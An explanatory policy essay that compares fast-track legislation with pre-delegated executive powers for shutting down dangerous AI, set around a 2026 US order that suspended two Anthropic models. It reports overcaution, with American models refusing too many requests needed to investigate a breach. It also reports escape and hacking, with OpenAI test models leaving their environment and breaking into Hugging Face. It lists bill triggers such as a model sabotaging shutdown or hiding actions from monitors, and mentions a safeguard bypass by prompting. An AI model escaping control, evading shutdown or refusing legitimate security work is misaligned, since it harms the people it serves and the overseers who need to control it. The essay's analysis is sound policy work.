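# Fast-Track Lawmaking as an Alternative to Delegating Emergency AI Powers in Advance

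## Passing a law in days, or giving the power in advance

Fast-track lawmaking is the practice of passing a bill in days, and sometimes hours, instead of the months an ordinary bill needs. Legislatures have done it after terrorist attacks, bank failures and earthquakes. It might also be useful for artificial intelligence, because a government may have to act against a dangerous AI system sooner than an ordinary bill could pass. The more familiar remedy is to give the executive (a president, or ministers and their officials) emergency powers in advance. Under a fast-track procedure, the legislature keeps the power to decide and tries to decide in time.

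### Where the authority can come from

Suppose a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is running in a data center and breaking into hospital networks, and its developer cannot or will not stop it. (Bills usually define frontier models by the computing power or money used to develop them.) Officials want to order the data center to shut the model down. Such an order overrides property rights and contracts, so they need a law that authorizes it.

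The legislature may have passed a law years earlier that allows a minister to order a shutdown whenever a model poses a grave danger. This is pre-delegated power, meaning authority that a statute gives the executive before an emergency and that can be used without a further vote. The minister alone decides whether the danger is grave enough, and can act within the hour. The legislators decided about a whole class of cases, without knowing anything about this one.

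Without a statute granting the power in advance, the government can introduce a bill once a model has gone wrong and ask for a vote within days. The legislature then decides on the actual case, but officials cannot lawfully order a shutdown until the bill passes. Alternatively, officials can shut the model down immediately, on doubtful legal authority or none, and ask the legislature to approve the decision afterwards. Political theorists have long disputed whether a constitution should tolerate this after-the-fact ratification. A legislature can also combine these approaches by granting an interim power, a narrow executive power that lasts only until members have had time to vote.

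The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a large-scale example of delegating power in advance. When the president declares a national emergency, he can use powers scattered through many other statutes. Congress can end the emergency by passing a joint resolution, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), members had submitted 16 such resolutions by February 2025, and one had become law. A president who would otherwise need Congress to agree before he acted can therefore act first, and Congress may need two-thirds of each chamber to stop him.

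A fast-tracked law can still give the executive broad powers, so fast-tracking is an alternative to delegation only to the extent that the law is narrow. The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in under a week, and the House of Lords Library notes that it granted ministers extensive delegated powers. An emergency Act can even contain a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers change Acts of Parliament by order.

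### An ordinary bill in Congress

An ordinary bill in the US Congress has no timetable. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages. A member drafts the text, usually with help from the chamber's nonpartisan attorneys, and then introduces the bill. Introducing it takes minutes. The bill then goes to a committee, where most of the waiting happens because the chair chooses which bills the committee considers. If the chair takes up the bill, the committee may hold a hearing to take testimony from agencies, companies and citizens' groups. It may then hold a markup, where members vote on amendments and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

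Party leaders then decide whether to schedule the bill for debate and a vote in the full chamber. If it passes, the other chamber must agree to exactly the same text. That chamber can accept the bill as it stands, trade amendments with the first chamber, or send members to a conference committee to negotiate a compromise, which both chambers must approve. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill.

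A bill spends very little of its time in Congress being debated. It mostly waits in a queue, and most bills never leave it. The European Parliamentary Research Service counted 16,601 measures introduced in the Congress of 2019 to 2021, of which 2% became law, though the count includes some kinds of resolution that cannot become law. The Congressional Research Service's *Expedited or "Fast-Track" Legislative Procedures* (2015) observes that most members consider this slowness a virtue because it guards against laws that nobody has properly examined.

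### An ordinary bill at Westminster

In Britain the government controls the timetable of the House of Commons, the elected chamber, and many of the delays come before a bill reaches Parliament. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), a department must bid for a slot in the year's legislative program, and there are usually about twice as many bids as slots. A Cabinet committee must approve the policy before the department can send instructions to the government's professional drafters. The department also prepares explanatory notes, an impact assessment, a statement on human rights and a memorandum on any powers the bill delegates.

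After that the bill passes through five stages in each House. First reading is a formality. The customary minimum gaps between the others look like this:

| Gap | House of Commons | House of Lords |
|---|---|---|
| First reading to second reading (debate on the principle) | Two weekends | Two weekends |
| Second reading to committee (clause-by-clause examination) | A week to ten days | 14 days |
| Committee to report (further amendments) | One week | 14 days for long or complex bills |
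| Report to third reading (final consideration) | Usually none | Three sitting days |

The gaps alone add up to roughly ten weeks, excluding parliamentary holidays, and the Cabinet Office warns officials not to expect a bill to move even that fast. If the second House amends the bill, the two Houses pass it back and forth until they agree. An Act's main provisions normally take effect no earlier than two months after royal assent, the monarch's formal approval, unless the government's law officers and the Cabinet committee approve an earlier date. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, found that a year into the 2022–23 session, 22 of the government's 51 bills had become law.

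### How Congress shortens the stages

The House of Representatives can move very fast if its majority wants to. Most bills that reach the floor go through under "suspension of the rules", which caps debate at 40 minutes and forbids floor amendments but requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. If a bill lacks two-thirds support, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, can write a special rule for it. The House debates the rule for about an hour and adopts it by simple majority. The rule sets the length of debate on the bill and can bar all amendments. A bill can also reach the floor even if no committee has reported it.

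Passing a law in days is hardest in the Senate. The quickest route there is unanimous consent, in which a senator asks the chamber to take up a bill or accept a plan for debating it, and the request takes effect immediately unless any senator objects. Senate rules otherwise put no limit on most debates, so opponents can filibuster by keeping a debate open or threatening to, and a simple majority cannot end it.

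The Senate can end a filibuster through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 senators) agree, up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents can force this sequence twice, once on the motion to bring up the bill and once on the bill itself. Together, the two rounds can take about a week, even if the bill has 60 votes from the start.

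In the case of the model in the hospital networks, how fast Congress could act depends almost entirely on how many senators agree. If none objects, both chambers could pass a bill in a day. If 60 support it but others object, it could take a week or more. If 41 keep opposing it, the bill cannot pass, even if it is short and has a large majority in the House.

### How Westminster shortens the stages

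In the Commons, ministers need only a majority to fast-track a bill. The Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation* explains that they propose an allocation of time order (the "guillotine") or a similar business motion, which fixes how many hours each stage will get. An emergency bill usually has its committee stage in the chamber, where all members can take part, so it doesn't have to wait for a separate committee to meet.

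The government has no guaranteed majority in the unelected House of Lords. A standing order dating from 1715 bars the Lords from taking two stages of a bill on the same day unless peers agree to suspend the order. Ministers can also introduce duplicate bills in both Houses at once, so that the Lords can hold their opening debate while the Commons is still considering its own copy. This can save up to a month.

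If Parliament is away, the Speaker of the Commons can recall it, but only at the government's request, according to Hansard Society research on the rule. Parliament returned on Saturday, April 12, 2025, to consider a bill to keep a steelworks at Scunthorpe open. The agenda in UK Parliament's *What's on* (2025) begins with the timetable motion at 11 a.m., followed directly by second reading. Both Houses passed the bill and it became law that day, the BBC reported. The Hansard Society could find only two other occasions on which both Houses had returned to take a bill through every stage in a day.

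Ministers can also fast-track a bill at a slower pace. They introduced a nationality bill on May 24, 2023, after a court judgment had put some people's citizenship in doubt. The Commons took all its remaining stages on June 6, and the Lords finished on June 21. The whole process took four weeks, and members had nearly two weeks to read the bill before the first debate.

Even with these devices, someone still has to settle the policy and draft the bill, and the Institute for Government lists the strain this puts on departments and drafters among the dangers of fast-tracking. A bill written before an emergency and kept ready for introduction can save time on both if its drafters anticipated the emergency well enough.

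### One-off decisions and standing rules

The fast-tracking described so far is one-off, in which members decide, when a bill arrives, to shorten its stages. Congress also has standing fast-track rules, adopted in advance and normally within a statute on the same subject, that guarantee a later bill of a given kind a vote by a deadline. The closed timetable for trade bills is the best-known example.

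The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003) lists five parts of a complete set of fast-track rules. The committee has a deadline, and if it misses the deadline, members can take the bill away from it. The bill then has a right to reach the floor, where debate is short and amendments are barred, and each chamber must deal promptly with an identical bill from the other. If any part is missing, opponents can use the gap to stall the bill. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 days to act on a resolution to end an emergency and the chamber three more, but it doesn't explicitly provide a way to enforce those deadlines, and both chambers have handled all 16 such resolutions through other procedures.

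Standing fast-track rules guarantee a vote on a bill but not its passage. This adds little in the House, where a majority can already get a vote. It matters much more in the Senate, where a cap on debate prevents a filibuster and lets 51 senators pass a bill that would otherwise need 60 votes. In exchange, members give up the power to amend the bill, because otherwise the two chambers might pass different versions and never agree on one.

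Members also have to describe the measure before they know what the emergency will be. The Trade Act of 1974 even prescribes the operative words of one type of resolution, with blanks for a country and a date. The more specific the description, the more a fast-track rule resembles power delegated in advance but subject to a vote.

Fast-track rules can't fully guarantee a vote, because each chamber can waive or repeal them and no court will enforce them. The Senate can set them aside by unanimous consent. The House can do so by majority vote, so a House majority that doesn't want the vote can cancel it.

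### What scrutiny consists of

The speed of passing a law is easier to measure than the scrutiny lost by rushing it. "Scrutiny" is too vague a term for comparing laws, so it helps to break it into five elements: time to read the text, evidence from outsiders, the chance to amend, a recorded vote, and later review.

Legislatures that rush a bill usually cut reading time first. British members ordinarily have two weekends with a bill before they debate it. Ministers published the steel bill 90 minutes before the debate. The debate lasted three hours, which PoliticsHome gives as the average for the second reading of a government bill in the previous Parliament, so members had a fairly normal amount of time to discuss the bill but very little time to read it.

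Outsiders give evidence at hearings in Congress and at witness sessions in Commons committees. People who run data centers, for example, may notice that a clause cannot work as written. But a rushed bill that gets no such evidence would often have had none at normal speed either. The Institute for Government found that only 27% of British bills over five parliamentary sessions had even one session of oral evidence, and a congressional committee can send a bill to the floor without a hearing.

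Members amend a bill to fix problems they find by reading it and hearing evidence. They can lose the chance to do so formally, as under suspension of the rules, or in practice, as when they may propose changes but have only an hour to write them.

A recorded vote lets voters see who supported a law. It takes only minutes, so urgency is a poor reason to skip it, but the fastest procedures tend to do so. When the U.S. Senate passes a bill by unanimous consent, it doesn't record individual senators' positions. On March 13, 2020, Canada's House of Commons adopted a single motion that deemed a government finance bill to have passed every stage, including committee, and the Canadian Senate passed it the same day.

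Later review is the only element that a legislature can add back once the emergency is over. A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A stopgap Act is temporary as a whole, and members pass it quickly so that they can later replace it with one they have considered at normal pace. The House of Lords' *Legislative standards of the Constitution Committee* (2025) includes sunset clauses and review provisions among its tests for fast-tracked bills.

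Reviews are much weaker when someone has to choose to hold them. Under the National Emergencies Act, each chamber is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether an emergency should end. A Senate committee did so twice around 1980, over President Carter's Iran emergency. The Congressional Research Service found no public record after that of Congress or its committees discussing the end of any emergency until the Congress of 2005–2006. A sunset clause avoids this problem because the law lapses if nobody acts.

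## The United States in 2026: an order against two AI models and bills that did not pass

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced two frontier models off the market in a single evening. It used power Congress had already delegated in a 2018 export statute, so it needed no new vote. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Over the following months, members of Congress asked for the department's reasons and wrote bills to govern future orders, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

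### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, a US AI company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

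Researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards through prompting, and the government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems.

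Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company, "until further notice", to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

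The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The two sides described the danger very differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and could also be found by other public models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, sets out both accounts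 and treats the facts as unsettled.

Two weeks of private negotiation followed. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones identified the same flaws. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

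On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5. In his letter, he credited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He also reserved the right to adjust the license requirements again (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, 2026). Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

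Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. The company reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extremely strong. If that's right, the order cut off every user's access for 18 days and removed very little danger. But officials had to decide before these tests were finished, and a real threat could have looked much the same on June 12.

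### Using an export law as an off switch

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Congress therefore faced no deadline to reconsider these powers when companies began selling access to frontier models.

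One section of the Act requires the president to set up a process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies", according to the official text on GovInfo. The Commerce Secretary then controls exports of those technologies. In the copy of the section on FindLaw, the process must include a period for public comment, but the Secretary can use "interim controls", for example by informing a person that an export requires a license. Fuller regulations may replace these controls, but the controls do not lapse if Congress fails to vote.

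Lutnick relied on this provision and on a regulation about military intelligence, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The regulation concerns users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. Lutnick didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a message and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce had previously held that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and had treated cloud computing as a service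 outside the rules.

Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay disputes this argument because the same rules exempt compiled software, which a determined engineer can also work backward from. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce, and suggests that some answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. A ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards worked, which the two sides disagreed about.

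Rozenshtein also points out that the House had seen a gap in the law. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Five months later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access under the existing statute.

The bigger problem is that the law didn't fit the danger. An American could have used the bypass as easily as a foreigner, yet the order left Americans legally free to use Fable 5. They lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from everyone else. A control on foreign nationals could also keep some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model they needed to repair. A law Congress wrote for this case would probably have addressed the safeguards and ignored nationality.

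Courts were unlikely to provide quick relief. Another section of the Act exempts most export-control decisions from the general statute on agency rulemaking and judicial review (GovInfo). Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that access to a model is not an export. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### What Congress did about the order

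Congress had no formal role in the order. It could have passed a law overturning the order, but the president could have vetoed that law. Members' first public reactions, which CyberScoop (2026) collected the following Tuesday, were skeptical and cautious, and some members wanted more information before taking a position.

Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18. In their letter, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence Commerce had, whether it had followed the process the statute requires, and who could decide to restore access. They requested answers by June 26, and Lutnick partly lifted the controls that same day.

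Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, answered some of these questions at a House budget hearing in July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement.

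Kessler also explained how the order could affect companies it did not cover. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers, but not requiring them, to show the government their most capable models before release. When a member asked what would happen if the next company declined, Kessler replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model.

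OpenAI, another leading developer, had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners in June. The administration had asked it to, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A company has more reason to comply with a request two weeks after an order of this kind. Power delegated in advance can therefore change what companies do even when officials don't use it, and Congress then has even less to review.

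Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Pentagon had then labeled it a "supply chain risk". Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the June order, but Commerce had no good way to prove that it didn't, because the order came in a private letter that gave no reasons. A public vote on stated grounds would not rule out favoritism, but it would let outsiders examine those grounds.

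A different kind of incident occurred in July, when some models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and, without being instructed to, broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Five Democratic senators described the incident in an August 4 letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). They added that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused too many of the necessary requests.

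The senators wanted the government to be able to act quickly against such risks, and they wanted a statute to set the standards. They gave the administration 30 days to explain its current standards. Nearly eight weeks after the June order, they were still asking which legal authorities the government meant to use and what would lead it to lift a restriction.

### Two bills from July

Two of the four members who wrote to Lutnick introduced bills in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The printed drafts are dated July 13 and July 22, so both members had a text within six weeks of the order.

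Both bills would delegate power in advance. They differ from the June order and from each other mainly in the limits they set:

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary |
| Ground for an order | Export risk | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Expiry of an order | "Until further notice" | None | 45 days at first, then renewable periods of 90 days |
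| Maximum civil penalty for disobeying | Not stated in public accounts | $20 million a day | $10 million a day |
| Notice to Congress | None before the order | A report, with no deadline | Within three days |
| Vote in Congress | None | None | None |

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could act once a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count:

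- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- the model behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

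Only the second trigger requires harm. The fourth could be very broad, since AI models often pursue goals that nobody intended, usually in trivial ways. The bill gives serious examples, such as a model that gains access to its own weights, but doesn't limit the definition to them.

The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order the company to stop the model from answering, cut off some or all of its users, or shut it down. The action would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary.

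A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no standard for judging the order. A ruling that came months later might do little to help a developer whose model earns millions of dollars a day.

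The Secretary would have to report each order and the finding behind it to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. Neither the orders nor the power to issue them would expire. The bill does not provide for a vote in Congress or any procedure for lifting an order other than the company's appeals.

The bill would also have the Secretary "update by rule" the definitions of the companies and models it covers, within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. At Westminster this would come close to a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers change an Act by regulation.

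The two cases from the summer show how hard it is to describe an emergency in advance. The June bypass probably would not have been a covered incident, because a person got the model to do something, and the model had not concealed anything or pursued a goal of its own. The Hugging Face break-in looks like the loss of control that Lieu had in mind, but it began during a test, and the bill excludes whatever happens in "structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the government could answer that a test is no longer structured once the model has left it.

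The definition of a covered company might cause more trouble. A company must have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If the phrase means the particular model, the bill would not have covered Fable 5, which had earned nothing in 2025. If it means frontier models in general, there is no problem. A committee could clarify the phrase with a few words in a markup, but legislators can miss this kind of mistake when they pass a bill in a day.

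#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte's bill is much longer, because it also regulates how developers manage risk before anything goes wrong. Its emergency power depends on there being an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by helping with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

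The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close at hand, but the disaster itself need not be. A model that might cause a disaster in two years could arguably present such a risk today.

The Secretary of Commerce would start with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary judgment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time.

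The 45-day lapse is an improvement on "until further notice". It also resembles an interim power, since 45 days would give Congress time to consider a bill. But the Secretary alone decides whether to extend the order, and can renew it any number of times. A Secretary could keep a model off the market for years without a vote in Congress, as long as the findings survived in court.

Developers would also have to wait for court review. They could ask the department for a hearing within ten days, and it would have 30 days to decide. Except on constitutional claims, no judge could review a provisional order until a final order was issued. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, a judge might never review it. The June episode lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended without any court considering the evidence.

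Congress would at least have known more, because the Secretary would have had to send four committees a copy of the order and its preliminary basis within three days. In June, the deadline would have been the 15th, three days before the House members wrote to ask for the basis.

The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only means by which anyone in the executive branch, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Courts could not read any other law as authorizing such a restriction unless that law expressly referred to the section, so the drafters of a later emergency Act would need to include that reference. An official might still get around the section by giving a different reason for the restriction. Lutnick relied on rules about exports and military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same.

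The introduced text also contains an ordinary drafting error, repeatedly referring to lettered subsections of its definitions section, which has only numbered paragraphs. One of these broken references is in the definition of the developers whom the Secretary could restrict. A court would probably work out what the drafters meant, and normal committee work would correct the error long before that. An emergency bill might have only an afternoon for such corrections, compared with the months available for the FRONTIER Act.

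### Anthropic's draft and the states

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The draft sets a similar threshold, an imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but leaves the final decision to a federal judge in Washington. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), Commerce would have to ask the judge to suspend a model, and no other part of the executive could suspend one. Outside evaluators who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell Commerce.

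Getting a judge's approval takes longer than getting a Secretary's signature but much less time than passing a law. Federal courts can grant temporary restraining orders within a day when the evidence is strong. If a judge's approval had been required on June 12, Commerce would have had to present its evidence to someone outside the executive branch, which might have exposed a weak case before millions of people lost access. But Anthropic would be subject to this law, and a high threshold suits a company that doesn't want the government to stop its models.

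The draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override some state laws, which is one of the main points of conflict. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but gives no official the power to shut a model down. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully.

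The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. Supporters of a single national rule see this as the purpose of a federal law. Politico found that Democrats have resisted such provisions. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic, after criticism of its own draft, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

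### The House goes home in September

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned in September that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in June, days before the Commerce order, that the government should be able to block models that outside assessments found unacceptably dangerous.

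The House planned to recess from the middle of the month until early November so that members could campaign for the midterm elections. A group of Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. They granted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate AI, but not about the need for Congress to act, according to CBS News in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By September 17, 107 Democrats, about a quarter of the House, had made the request, according to Stan (2026) in *Action, not vacation*.

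McDaniel (2026) reported in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* that Johnson let the House leave early and that it was not due back until after the elections. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had drafted another bill on catastrophic risks. Thune's involvement mattered because he controls the Senate's schedule, but most bills there still need 60 votes.

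By early December none of these proposals had become law. They will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass them first. If they lapse, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and begin with a new set of committees. The Commerce Department still has the power it used in June.

Congress would have had trouble responding quickly to an emergency during the recess, whereas the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Commerce could have sent a letter the same evening. The Speaker can call members back, and the Constitution allows the president to convene both chambers on extraordinary occasions, but several hundred members would have had to leave their campaigns and return to Washington.

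### Would a faster procedure have helped?

Commerce stopped Fable 5 within hours of sending its letter, while Congress went almost six months without passing a law on the subject. The comparison is unfair to Congress in one respect, because the executive could act so fast thanks to legislators having given it the power in 2018. The 2026 bills would have created similar permanent powers for AI and, in the case of the FRONTIER Act, a system of audits and licensed evaluators. Nobody introduced a short bill to stop or restore one model, so there is no direct evidence from that year of how long Congress would have taken to act on one.

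A skeptic would say procedure had little to do with the result. Members disagreed about who should hold the power, how much harm should justify using it, and whether states should keep their own laws. Even the Democrats who wanted the House to stay did not agree on a single text. A deadline cannot make a senator who opposes overriding state law vote to do so. If members had faced a compulsory vote in September, they might have rejected every bill.

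The skeptic is largely right about the permanent bills. But lack of agreement cannot be the whole explanation, because neither chamber held a final vote on the July bills, so nobody knows how many members would have supported them. To force a vote that the majority's leaders oppose, House members generally need 218 signatures on a discharge petition, about twice the number who asked for the recess to be delayed.

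Lawmakers can also be slow when they broadly agree. The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk AI systems from August 2, 2026, and the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, to postpone them. The deadline was fixed, and the central aim of moving some dates was fairly simple. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still took more than six months to pass the postponement through the EU's ordinary procedure, which is far too long for an emergency that unfolds over days.

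Congress might also find it easier to agree on a single-case bill than on a permanent system, because members would not need to settle the future of state regulation to shut down a model that was attacking hospitals. In June, though, several members of both parties doubted that Commerce had a good case, and Congress might well have refused to bar anyone from Fable 5. That refusal would have been the better decision if Anthropic's tests were sound, but if the government was right about the danger, the need to persuade Congress would have left the model available for days longer.

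Standing fast-track rules might have kept a Senate minority from blocking a bill, but the House majority could still have waived the rules and adjourned.

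## Trade agreements: guaranteed votes since 1974

Congress has used fast-track rules for trade since the 1970s, with long interruptions. These rules cover whole bills that can change many statutes at once, as an AI bill might, while most other fast-track rules cover short resolutions that approve or reject something the president has proposed. In April 2008, a House majority set the trade rules aside to avoid a vote on an agreement with Colombia.

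### Promises that only Congress could keep

The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs and regulate foreign commerce, but presidents negotiate with foreign governments. From 1934, Congress delegated some of its tariff power by letting presidents agree to tariff cuts within set limits and put them into effect by proclamation. Negotiators later turned to other trade barriers, such as the ways customs officers value goods. Many of these rules were in statutes, so Congress had to pass a law before a president could carry out an agreement to change them.

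US negotiators made two such promises in the Kennedy Round, international trade talks that ended in 1967. One was to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of calculating tariffs on certain chemicals, mostly dyes and pigments. Customs officers applied the tariff to the price of the American product, which was usually higher than that of the import. If a foreign dye cost $1 and its American equivalent cost $2, a 40% tariff came to 80 cents. The Harvard Crimson reported in August 1967 that the chemical industry was lobbying hard against the repeal, and Congress left the method in place for another twelve years.

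The other promise was a code on dumping, which means selling exports for less than their fair value. The United States and 17 other countries signed it on June 30, 1967, according to the Senate Finance Committee. The following year Congress told officials to follow the existing American statute wherever the code conflicted with it.

These failures damaged the credibility of American negotiators, as the committee later acknowledged in its report on the *Bipartisan Trade Promotion Authority Act of 2002*. Congress could amend a bill so that it no longer matched the agreement, or never vote on it. A government that expects either outcome has good reason to hold back its best offer, since it may have to bargain again.

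President Nixon asked for a remedy in 1973. The House passed a bill that would have let agreements take effect unless Congress vetoed them. James Burke, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it should be called the "Trade Power Transfer Act", according to *The Rise and Fall of Fast Track Trade Authority*, a critical history by Public Citizen, a consumer group that has campaigned against many trade agreements. In the summer of 1974 Senator Herman Talmadge got the administration to concede that it needed only a time limit and a vote on the whole agreement. The Senate then replaced the veto with a vote of approval.

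Under the House version, an agreement would have become law if Congress did nothing, but the Senate version required a majority vote in each chamber. That change made the procedure a real alternative to delegation. President Ford signed the *Trade Act of 1974* on January 3, 1975.

### How section 151 works

The process starts long before there is a bill. Section 102 of the Act requires the president to notify both chambers at least 90 days before he enters into an agreement. He must also consult the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee, which handle trade and taxes, and any other committee whose laws the agreement would affect. A 2015 statute also requires 90 days' notice before talks begin and lets any member see the relevant documents, including classified ones.

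After signing the agreement, the president sends Congress the text, a draft "implementing bill" and an explanation of how the bill would change existing law. An implementing bill approves the agreement and makes only the legal changes "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out. This limit should keep out unrelated provisions, though Public Citizen complains that some got into the bills of the early 1990s.

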